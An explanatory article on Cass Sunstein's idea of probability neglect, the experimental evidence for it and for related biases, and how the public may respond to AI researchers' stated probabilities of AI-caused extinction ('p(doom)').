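# Probability neglect and the public use of doom estimates in AI policy

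## What probability neglect and doom estimates are

Probability neglect is the habit of responding to how bad an outcome is with little or no regard for how likely it is. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named it in *Probability Neglect* (2002), an essay he published a year after the September 11 attacks, when many Americans had given up flying and some were buying gas masks.

A doom estimate, or p(doom), is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. AI researchers and company heads have given such estimates for years, ranging from zero to above 99%. The estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

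If Sunstein is right that fear makes people disregard probability, it is unclear how they respond to a doom estimate such as a 10% chance of human extinction. They may take the number into account, or they may react only to the word "extinction", in which case 1% or 40% would have had the same effect.

### What Sunstein claimed

Sunstein wrote that under intense emotion, "people tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood." One of his examples is the traveller who stays at home or takes the train in the weeks after an unexplained plane crash. Some admit that the statistical risk is exceedingly small but still refuse to fly, partly to avoid the anxiety.

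Judging whether people respond too strongly to a risk requires a standard, usually expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Sunstein gives the example of a possible $900 loss. The expected loss is 90 cents if the chance is 1 in 1,000, and 0.9 cents if it is 1 in 100,000. A cautious person may pay more than 90 cents to remove the larger risk, just as people who buy insurance pay more than their expected loss, and Sunstein even allows for someone who would pay $100. But paying the same $100 to remove either risk is inconsistent with the standard theory, because one risk is a hundred times the other.

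The same arithmetic applies to lives. Suppose a chemical gives each of a town's 100,000 residents a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal cancer. The expected toll is 100 deaths. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is one. Other things equal, a town that would spend $10 million against the larger danger should spend about $100,000 against the smaller. It may reasonably spend more than that, since some precautions cost the same whatever the risk, but it should not spend as much on the smaller danger as on the larger.

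Sunstein wrote that large differences in probability often change behaviour, but that when emotions run high they change it far less than the theory predicts. He criticised people for treating a 1% chance of something as nearly equivalent to a 10% chance, or even a 99% chance. He drew on experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, and he also reported that people are rather insensitive to differences among very small probabilities even when they are calm. He counted the opposite mistake, treating a real risk as though it did not exist, as probability neglect too.

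Identifying probability neglect therefore requires changing the probability, keeping the outcome the same, and seeing whether the reaction changes. A strong reaction alone is not evidence of neglect, because someone alarmed by a 10% chance of dying may be weighing that chance well.

### Errors that look like it

The person who will not board the plane could be making any of several mistakes, and they have different remedies.

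A traveller may believe that crashes are common because she saw wreckage on the news. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sunstein cites earthquake insurance, which people rush to buy after an earthquake and gradually drop as the memory fades. Availability distorts the estimate, so a trustworthy statistic could in principle correct it. Probability neglect occurs at a later step, after people have accepted the statistic, as the travellers in Sunstein's example have. The two often occur together because a vivid crash both raises the traveller's estimate and frightens her.

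Or she may know the odds and give them too much weight, acting on one in a million as if it were one in ten thousand. This is called probability weighting, and it is part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. It helps explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. Someone who overweights small probabilities still responds when they change, and would feel better on a safer airline, while someone who neglects probability responds little or not at all.

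The line between probability neglect and prospect theory is not sharp. Sunstein concedes that one might see prospect theory as describing a form of probability neglect, and Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the psychologists who ran the shock experiment, wrote of a "pronounced overweighting of small probabilities". Sunstein mainly adds a claim about the cause, giving strong emotion a special role that it doesn't have in prospect theory.

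Base-rate neglect is probably the error least like probability neglect, although its name is the most similar. Someone who makes it cares about the probability but works it out wrongly from the evidence. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If 1,000 people take the test, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so a positive result means roughly a 2% chance of illness. Someone who answers "95%" has ignored how rare the disease is. The traveller would make the same mistake if she took a strange engine noise as near-proof of a crash, ignoring how many planes make strange noises and land safely.

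### Probabilities without past cases

A doom estimate is a subjective probability, a number that expresses a person's degree of belief. It cannot be calculated from past cases, as an airline regulator calculates a crash rate from counts of flights and crashes, because there are no observed cases of anyone building a machine far more intelligent than its makers.

People often interpret such a number as a bet. A person whose probability for an event is 10% should regard odds of nine to one against it as fair. Bets on most events can be settled later, and a forecaster who makes hundreds of them builds a track record. If humans went extinct, no one would be left to collect, so a bet on extinction only makes the speaker think about what she believes.

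Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, that there is no standard method for arriving at a p(doom). Each estimate depends on a person's judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make it pursue the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem), and how well governments will cope. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure of 10% used inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

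In a footnote, Sunstein distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. He allows that under uncertainty people might do well to concentrate on the worst case. So if no one can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, a listener who thinks only about the catastrophe is not obviously making an error, because she has no probability to neglect. People who accuse the public of probability neglect over AI therefore need the doom estimates, or some other estimates, to be informative.

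### Where the term came from

The term p(doom) borrows its notation from probability theory, where P(x) stands for the probability of x. The French-language Canadian newspaper L'Express, relying on a 2023 *New York Times* article, credits the term's first use to a Boston programmer in 2009 and its later popularity to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has argued for many years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum whose members like to attach numbers to their beliefs, the programmer asked why people so consistently overestimated p(doom). He meant the end of the world in general, not specifically from AI.

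For a long time, only such people used the phrase "p(doom)". *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction* (Crouse, 2025) describes it as something once considered a dark joke. The phrase spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, began to warn the public about AI. Interviewers started asking for a figure.

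Isaac King (2024), who worried about AI himself, complained in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the term had become a shibboleth. Some people gave a high number to show which group they belonged to, and opponents used the word "doomer" to dismiss the whole group. King wanted people who feared an AI catastrophe to drop the term, but they kept using it. By 2025, Grey and Segerie were describing it as a serious metric used by researchers, policymakers and industry leaders.

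### What a bare figure leaves open

King's first objection was that nobody can tell what the number refers to. Two figures that Axios printed side by side in September 2026 support this. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

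The percentages alone do not show that the chief executive is more than twice as pessimistic as his own safety researcher. Hubinger named an outcome and a period. Amodei's phrase, as reported, has no date, and it could cover many outcomes short of extinction, such as a lasting dictatorship or a war. One person could therefore hold both views without contradiction.

The largest source of confusion is which outcome counts as doom. Specialists distinguish between catastrophes that humanity could recover from and existential ones, which either end humanity or permanently close off most of what it might have become. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would not count as existential if the survivors could rebuild, but a future in which nobody dies might. The LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people who give the same number may have different outcomes in mind,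 since one may be thinking of machines that kill humans for their atoms and the other of a slow loss of control in which everyone goes on living very well. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which surveyed readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, had to ask them to pick the mildest scenario that they would still call doom.

Another commenter on King's essay describes how this can lead two people to misunderstand each other. One speaker gives 90%, meaning that humans will very probably lose control of their future. The other gives 5%, meaning that AI will probably not kill everyone, and adds that building it is worth the risk. Both expect humans to lose control, but the second speaker is willing to accept that in order to build AI. They think they disagree about the facts, but they differ in how much they mind humans losing control.

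Doom estimates also cover different periods. King lists versions of the question that run from five years to two hundred, and he notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. The period matters because some people, as a commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out, expect today's kind of AI to stall and its successor to be very dangerous, so they would give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Other speakers give no date and mean the chance of disaster if someone builds superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of killing everyone. The same beliefs give her a p(doom) of 50% on the conditional question and 10% on the ten-year question, ignoring other routes to disaster.

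Last, the listener needs to know what precautions the speaker is assuming. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15%, taking into account the efforts he expected people to make to prevent it. Without those efforts, he thought, it would be more like 50%. Someone deciding whether to take precautions needs both numbers, since the difference between them is how much the precautions would reduce the risk. A single figure that already includes the expected response can discourage that response, because the more confident the speaker is that people will heed the danger, the lower the number, and the less reason the audience sees to heed it.

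Christiano also gave a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly spoils its future, for any reason, within ten years of building powerful AI, and an 11% probability that most humans die in an AI takeover. Grey and Segerie list him at 46% in a passage that begins with a survey average for extinction. Just below the list, they warn that definitions of doom differ and that many experts give no timeframe. Copied without that warning, the list gives readers the wrong idea of what Christiano thinks.

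### Two worries about stating a number

The first worry is that a high estimate frightens people so much that they stop caring how likely the harm is. Axios made the comparison with a plane, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Almost nobody would tolerate that or ask how he had reached the figure. If the public would react identically to one in a hundred, or one in ten thousand, then the size of the estimate doesn't affect their judgment, and they would give no credit to a safety measure that cut the danger tenfold. Sunstein thought that this sort of insensitivity could push governments into extensive regulation of remote dangers, and that both public-spirited and self-interested politicians could exploit it.

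The second worry is the opposite, that people will dismiss a low probability of extinction because it is low. In everyday life a 5% chance of rain is a reason to leave the umbrella at home, and people may treat a 5% chance of extinction the same way. But with about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of everyone dying has an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting people who would have been born later. King also worried that people would dismiss both the estimate and the risk when they heard them together, because he wrote that most people find explicit probabilities odd, as they do the idea that AI might kill them.

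## How strong emotion weakens the response to probability

To test for probability neglect, most experimenters give different people different probabilities of the same bad outcome and ask each person how much they would pay to avoid it. If Sunstein is right, that amount should depend less on the probability when the outcome is frightening.

### Shocks, cash and kisses

The experiment he relies on most comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people to imagine taking part in a study with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and to state the most they would pay to avoid it. Other people answered the same question about some chance of a $20 penalty. Each person heard only one probability.

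The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The expected losses were 20 cents and $19.80, so people overpaid to avoid the small chance but still offered eighteen times as much to avoid the large one. The median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, an increase of less than half.

*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports a median price of $19.86 for avoiding a shock that was certain to happen. People therefore thought the shock about as bad as losing $20, which makes the comparison between the two fair. The price rose by only $3 as the chance of a shock went from 1% to 99%, then by almost $10 between 99% and certainty. Different people priced each probability, so some of that last jump may be due to chance.

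Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that people respond to the feeling an outcome arouses when they think about it. The thought of a shock is unpleasant, and it may be about as unpleasant at a 1% chance as at 99%. This fits experiments that Sunstein cites, in which people waited through a countdown to a possible shock. Their measured physiological arousal varied with the shock's stated strength but not with its stated probability.

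Probability can still affect people's choices when it barely affects their feelings. Sunstein also describes a study in which people named the most they would pay for various risky investments. Their prices changed with the probabilities, but their reported worry hardly did. So a listener could be equally frightened by a 1% and a 40% doom estimate and still want different policies for each.

Paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock may also not be a mistake. Someone who expects to spend the wait in dread whatever the odds might sensibly pay something to avoid the dread itself. Rottenstreich and Hsee's prices can't separate what people would pay to avoid the dread from what they would pay to avoid the shock.

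Zeckhauser and Sunstein tried to study dread by varying the wait before a shock. They asked Harvard law students how much money they would demand to accept a shock, either right after class or after a class one year later. For some students the shock was certain, and for others it had a 1% chance. Students whose price was below the experimenters' offer would take part and be paid the full offer, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

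The median demand for the shock after class was $50, whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance of happening. For the shock a year later, the median was $100 when it was certain and $50 when the chance was 1%. The means were about twice as high under certainty, but a few students demanded huge sums, so Zeckhauser and Sunstein compared ranks instead and found nothing close to a significant difference. Each group had only 12 to 23 students, and a null result from groups that small usually means little. But a student who would take $50 for a certain shock should want about 50 cents for a 1% chance of one, and even a small study should detect a hundredfold difference.

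The longer wait made no significant difference either. This is weak evidence against the idea that people mainly pay to avoid dread, although Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that people may be bad at imagining how anxious they will be.

Rottenstreich and Hsee applied their theory to hope as well as fear. In another of their experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was chosen by 35% of people when they were certain to get the prize they picked, and by 70% when they had only a 1% chance of getting it. They argue that people can still daydream about the kiss when the chance is 1%, whereas a 1% chance of $50 stirs little feeling.

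This result did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which repeated 28 published findings on large samples, put the choice to 7,218 people. The kiss was preferred by 47% at a 1% chance and by 51% under certainty, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the original. The original finding rested on very few people. If its two groups were of equal size, 14 out of 20 people chose the kiss in one and 7 out of 20 in the other.

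The failure to replicate the kiss result is a reason to trust the shock result less, because both came from the same theory and the same paper. It doesn't refute the shock result, which concerns fear and is based on prices rather than choices. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the kiss replication as the only attempt to repeat any of the paper's experiments. The Harvard study comes closest to repeating the shock experiment, but it used a different question.

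### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein ran his own experiment on a more realistic danger. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water, using figures close to those the US Environmental Protection Agency was then considering. He randomly assigned the students to four groups. Two groups were given a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, and two were given a risk of 1 in 100,000. At each risk level, one group read only that it was a risk of cancer, while the other read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Each student chose one of seven amounts: $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 or more.

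Zeckhauser and Sunstein later gave the same questions to 67 students at Harvard. The table shows mean payments, with medians in brackets.

| Students | Description of the cancer | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Larger mean divided by smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago | Plain | $71.25 ($25) | $194.44 ($100) | 2.7 |
| Chicago | Vivid | $132.95 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) | 1.8 |
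| Chicago | Both together | $103.57 ($50) | $220.73 ($100) | 2.1 |
| Harvard | Plain | $59.21 ($25) | $241.25 ($100) | 4.1 |
| Harvard | Vivid | $211.67 ($200) | $250.00 ($100) | 1.2 |

On the standard theory, an ordinary risk-averse person should pay at least ten times as much to remove a risk that is ten times as large. No group came close to that, even with the plain description. The students were therefore already insensitive to probability without being frightened, and Sunstein's experiment tests whether the vivid description made them more so.

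It is unclear whether strong emotion weakened the response to probability in the Chicago study, as Sunstein says himself. The tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by 173% under the plain description and by 81% under the vivid one, but the difference was not statistically significant. In dollars the increases were nearly the same, $123 and $108. Students who added $50 or $60 for a horrible cancer, whatever the odds, would produce much the same pattern. The vivid description alone raised the mean payment from $129.61 to $188.33, and that increase wasn't significant either.

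The Harvard results are stronger. Under the plain description, students paid about four times as much to remove the larger risk, and the difference was highly significant. Under the vivid description, the means were close and the median was lower for the larger risk. One sentence in the draft attributes the significant difference to the "emotional" description, but this must be a slip, because the table and the later discussion both attribute it to the plain one. The groups had only 13 to 20 students each, though, so a few people ticking $800 would shift any of these means substantially.

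The form of the question probably reduced the ratios too. Sunstein asked about eliminating the risk, and people pay a premium to reduce a risk to zero. If that premium is the same whether they start from 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, it lowers the ratio between the two payments even if emotion plays no part. He also warns that the medians are crude because respondents had no option between $100 and $200.

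If a million people each paid the Chicago mean of $132.95 to remove the smaller vivid risk, they would spend about $133 million to prevent one expected death. People facing the larger vivid risk would spend about $24 million per death prevented. A government that followed these preferences could save more lives with the same money by moving some of it from the smaller risk to the larger.

### Two formulas

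Rottenstreich and Hsee interpreted their results as probability weighting that emotion distorts further. Sunstein's claim, in its strongest form, is that a frightened person gives no weight to probability at all. The two accounts predict different responses when an estimate rises from 1% to 10%.

In prospect theory, a person multiplies how bad an outcome is by a decision weight, w(p), in place of the probability p. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory uses

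w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.69.

The parameter γ measures how closely the weight follows the probability. If γ were 1, the weight would equal p.

For a 1% chance, the numerator is 0.01 to the power 0.69, or about 0.042. Adding 0.99 to the power 0.69, about 0.993, gives 1.035, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051. w(0.01) is therefore 0.042 divided by 1.051, or about 0.04. The same steps for a 10% chance give about 0.17. A person with these weights reacts to a 1% chance as though it were 4%, and to a 10% chance as though it were 17%. She overreacts to both, but she still cares about four times as much when the probability rises tenfold.

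The formula fits the cash penalty well. Someone for whom losing $20 is twice as bad as losing $10 would pay about 79 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and, since the weight at 99% is about 0.95, $18.90 to avoid a 99% chance. The actual medians were $1 and $18. People would pay close to $20 to avoid a shock that was sure to happen, so the formula gives nearly the same two prices for the shock, but the actual medians were $7 and $10.

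Under pure neglect, the weight is zero when the outcome is impossible and the same for every probability above zero. Someone with these weights would pay the same amount to avoid a 1%, 10% or 99% chance of a shock. She would pay nothing for a precaution that cut the chance from 10% to 1%, and the full amount for one that eliminated it. The shock medians are much closer to this pattern than to the 1992 formula, but the medians differ from one another, and the price jumped at certainty. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed a curve that is steep near impossibility and near certainty and fairly flat in between.

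A very flat curve is hard to tell from a completely flat one. Later researchers have used another weighting function, which Goldstein and Einhorn proposed in 1987:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The extra parameter, δ, raises or lowers the whole curve. As γ approaches zero, p^γ and (1 − p)^γ both approach 1, and the weight approaches δ/(δ + 1) whatever the probability. In this version, pure neglect is the limiting case of probability weighting, where sensitivity to probability is zero. An experiment can still test whether a particular person's choices can be explained without any such sensitivity.

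### Drugs with side effects

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, tested this with choices between medicines. They first asked 40 students at the University of Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as fever, insomnia and memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs and between pairs of money losses, which were matched to the amounts each student had said they would pay.

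Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for A and 2.50 francs for B, so B is the better choice. But someone who follows the minimax rule, which compares only the worst outcomes and ignores their probabilities, will choose A because fever is milder than insomnia. In the matching money problem, the student chooses between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

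The students should have made the same choice in both versions, since they had set the prices themselves, but they reversed it 46% of the time. Expected value best described the choices of 60% of them when they chose between money losses and 30% when they chose between drugs. The minimax rule best described 5% for money and 45% for drugs. A similar study with 80 students and pleasant outcomes, such as a sea view or a swimming pool on a hotel holiday, also found that more people ignored probabilities when the prizes were not money.

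In a third study, with 96 students, Pachur and colleagues hid the outcomes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recorded which boxes the students opened. In the money problems, students looked at outcomes and probabilities equally often, about 5.5 times each per problem. In the drug problems, they looked at outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times, and the minimax rule best described the choices of 76% of students. Students who cared nothing for probabilities would have had no reason to keep opening those boxes, so they seem to have looked at the odds and then often chosen as if they hadn't seen them.

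These classifications compared the minimax rule only with exact expected value, so a student who weighed probabilities in a distorted way could end up in the minimax group just because minimax fit better than expected value. Pachur and colleagues therefore also compared minimax with prospect theory. They pooled all the students' choices because 13 problems per person were too few to fit a curve for each student. Prospect theory fit the choices about money clearly better, but neither model fit better for side effects.

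Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, dealt with this by giving 82 students 44 problems of each kind, with probabilities from 0.3% to 98%. That let them fit the models to each student separately. They penalised prospect theory for its extra flexibility, because it has four adjustable parameters here and minimax has only one. They left a student unclassified if both models did worse than coin-tossing.

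With money losses, prospect theory, which gives probability a distorted weight, best described 95% of the students in the basic version of the experiment, and minimax, which ignores probability, described none. With side effects, the more emotional outcome, 31% fitted minimax and so appeared to ignore probability, 29% fitted prospect theory, and 40% fitted neither. Suter and colleagues also tried a mixed model, in which a calculating system and an emotional one that ignores probability both contribute to each choice. Its estimates gave the emotional system more influence over the drug choices, but the model did not explain the students' choices any better or leave fewer of them unexplained.

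Their average estimates show how much emotion flattened the curve. For money losses, γ was 0.49 and δ was 1.72, compared with 0.34 and 5.58 for side effects. Putting these values into the second formula gives the weights in the two middle columns of the table.

| Probability | Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula | Money losses, Suter and colleagues | Side effects, Suter and colleagues | Minimax rule |
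| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1 |

When the probability goes from 1% to 10%, the weight more than quadruples under the 1992 formula. With the students' money losses, it grows to 2.4 times its original size, and with their side effects it rises by only about a third. I would not rely on the exact figures.

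 They are averages over students who differed widely, including some whom the minimax rule describes better.

Emotion may not be the whole cause. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov suggested in 2010 that people use probabilities less with shocks and kisses because these outcomes don't come as numbers. People can calculate 1% of $20 but have no obvious way to calculate 1% of a shock. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing half of the students the monetary value they had given each side effect, printed beside its name. This made no detectable difference to their choices. The study also found that γ was lower for more upsetting outcomes than for milder ones of the same kind, both among money losses and among side effects. Both results point to emotion, although the more upsetting money losses were also larger.

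The emotions were not very strong, however. On a ten-point scale of how upset they would be, students rated the side effects an average of 6.3 and the matching money losses 5.7.

### Single numbers and hypothetical payments

Each person in the shock and arsenic experiments saw only one probability, which could partly explain why responses varied so little with probability. Few people have any sense of whether 1 in 100,000 is a high risk. Sunstein cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which each person considered a risk of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000, and the average insurance premium people offered to pay was the same for all three.

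Showing people several risks together does not eliminate probability neglect. In a study of serious road injuries that Sunstein also cites, people would pay only 20% more to reduce the risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although under the standard theory they should pay three times as much. In the side-effect experiments, both probabilities were available for every choice, but many students still chose as if they had not seen them.

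Doom estimates are mostly much larger than the risks in these surveys. A 1% chance of extinction is a thousand times the larger arsenic risk, and people have more practice with percentages than with chances of one in a million. The shock and side-effect experiments are therefore the closer comparison for someone who hears Hubinger's 10%. But the outcomes in those experiments were a brief pain and a week of fever or insomnia. Extinction might frighten people far more and make them even less sensitive to its probability, or it might seem too remote to frighten them at all.

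Most of the payments were also hypothetical, so a student could tick $200 without spending anything. Sunstein points to evidence that people do better with real money, since riskier jobs tend to pay higher wages and safer cars cost more. He also cites a study in which frequent flyers would give up less money and time than other travellers to reduce the risk of an air disaster, presumably because they would have to do so often. He argues that markets can correct for careless buyers if enough other buyers notice the difference.

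That correction is weaker in politics. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that people who demand protection from an environmental risk often don't pay for that protection. A voter who wants AI companies to stop work may bear little of the cost directly, so she has less reason than a frequent flyer to ask whether the danger is 1% or 10%.

### Fear as an expression of values

One study that Sunstein cites as evidence for probability neglect also supports a rival explanation. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste with reactions to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements from the ground. People responded in the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, but the difference in risk did affect their response to radon. When the two hazards were equally dangerous, people saw the waste as the greater threat and were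 readier to act against it. Sandman and colleagues found that this outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

Sunstein's explanation is that outrage drives out attention to probability. But a company or government imposes nuclear waste on its neighbours, whereas nobody is to blame for radon. People may object to the imposition itself, and that objection need not shrink tenfold when the risk does. Zeckhauser and Sunstein allow for something like this in a footnote, suggesting that people may want compensation for the outrage as well as the risk.

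Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, has made the broader version of this argument with the psychologist Paul Slovic and others. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), he called Sunstein's account the "irrational weigher" model, in which people would weigh costs and benefits properly if their biases did not get in the way. *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues' review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, proposed "cultural cognition" instead, the view that people's fears depend on their picture of a good society. On this view, an argument about nuclear power is partly about who should hold power and whom to trust with it, and probabilities can't settle that part.

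If public fear is a mistake, officials can reasonably set it aside and follow the experts' numbers, but if it expresses values, setting it aside overrules citizens on a question they have a right to decide. Kahan and colleagues did see one advantage in Sunstein's approach, which is that cost-benefit analysis hides the conflict over values and so may keep the law from becoming something cultural groups try to win from one another.

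Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to reason and gather information, rather than an alternative to it. He named social influence as one mechanism. If someone believes that a chemical is deadly because the people around her believe it, her belief may reveal a lot about her community, but it is still a belief about a fact and can be wrong. In his original essay, he had granted that people reasonably care about more than the number of deaths, such as whether a risk falls mainly on the poor, but he denied that such concerns explain most of the disagreement between experts and the public.

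In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied that cultural outlooks also shape experts' assessments of risk. They argued that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular fears as failures of reasoning.

The two sides are partly explaining different things. Cultural cognition is best suited to explaining why one person fears a hazard that her neighbour does not, while probability neglect is about whether the same hazard worries people less when it is less likely. People's views of society are unlikely to explain why they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Values are also unlikely to explain the arsenic results, because Sunstein assigned the descriptions at random, so students with different outlooks should have been spread fairly evenly across the groups. Kahan's reading could much more easily explain the nuclear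 waste result, since the two hazards differed in who was responsible for them.

AI resembles nuclear waste in that a few companies create the risk and everyone else is exposed to it. A woman who is as angry about a 1% chance of extinction as about a 10% chance may be neglecting probability, or she may think that no company has the right to impose either risk on other people. Asking how angry she is won't distinguish these explanations. A more useful question is whether she would want a safety measure that cut the chance from 10% to 1%. She could want it very much and still believe that the company had no right to impose the remaining 1% risk, whereas someone who neglects probability completely would see little point in the measure.

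## When people treat a small risk as no risk

The traveller who won't fly after a crash overreacts to a small probability. A man who lives on a flood plain without insurance may be making the opposite mistake. He may know that the river floods about once a century but treat that 1% annual chance as zero.

### Insurance against rare losses

*Insurance for low-probability hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) describes an experiment in which both reactions appeared. People bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with probabilities of loss from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. At that probability the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

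Ignoring an expected loss of 4 cents is hardly a mistake. But the bids split in much the same way when McClelland and colleagues raised the possible loss to $40, and they stayed split over 50 rounds.

A split like this makes averages misleading. If half of a group bid nothing and the other half bid $1 against an expected loss of 40 cents, the average of 50 cents would look like mild caution, although nobody was mildly cautious. Similarly, the median price of $7 in the shock experiment doesn't show how many people would have paid nothing.

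*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) describes an experiment with much larger sums at stake and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, whether they were given an exact probability or a vague one, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more. Making the vague probability a thousand times larger barely changed what people would pay.

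Homeowners' demand for flood and earthquake insurance is low even where premiums are subsidised. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001) write in *Ignoring Disaster* that people often fail to insure against rare, large losses even on very favourable terms. In the laboratory studies of *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation was that people refuse to protect themselves against risks below some threshold of probability. The laboratory evidence is mixed, though, because in later experiments with real losses and equal expected losses, people bought more insurance against the rarer loss.

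Going without insurance may also be sensible. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people weigh costs and benefits properly but have to spend time or money to find out how likely a rare event is. Suppose a woman with a $300,000 house doesn't know whether her yearly chance of losing it to a flood is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Her expected loss is $300 a year at the higher chance and $3 at the lower. If she thinks the lower chance is much more likely to be right, she may reasonably decide not to spend a weekend with flood maps and insurance quotes, so she will miss the policy even if it is a bargain.

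This explanation fits homeowners better than it fits the people in the laboratory. Many people in the high-stakes experiment refused to pay even though the experimenters had told them the exact probability, which left them nothing to find out.

### Odds learned from experience

People learn very little about a 1% risk from fifty rounds of experience. If the rounds are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a loss is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61%. Roughly three people in ten would have exactly one loss, and the rest would have more. The expected number of losses is one half, which nobody can observe, so people who judged only by what they had seen would put the risk either at zero or at 2% or more. Experience alone can therefore make some people in a group complacent and others worried.

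*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who learned odds this way with people who read them. In the study, 100 students in Haifa made a series of choices between two options. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's option. They could click as long as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money.

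In one problem, the students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss was slightly larger, at 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Only 25 students in each group faced any one problem, but five of the six differences were statistically significant.

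The students who clicked mostly stopped early, after a median of 15 clicks across both buttons. On average across the problems, 78% of these students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen that loss less often than expected chose the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

The students who read the odds gave the rare outcome more weight than its probability warranted, as prospect theory predicts. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the same difference could lead parents and doctors to disagree about a vaccine even when they have the same statistic. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while a doctor has vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen.

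Researchers dispute whether the students who clicked were underweighting the 32-point loss. Fox and Hadar (2006) attributed the gap to sampling error, objecting that a student who never saw the loss didn't know it existed and so can't have given it too little weight. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain the underweighting. The dispute matters for theories of choice, but a person who ignores a danger because she has seen too few cases is unprotected whichever side is right.

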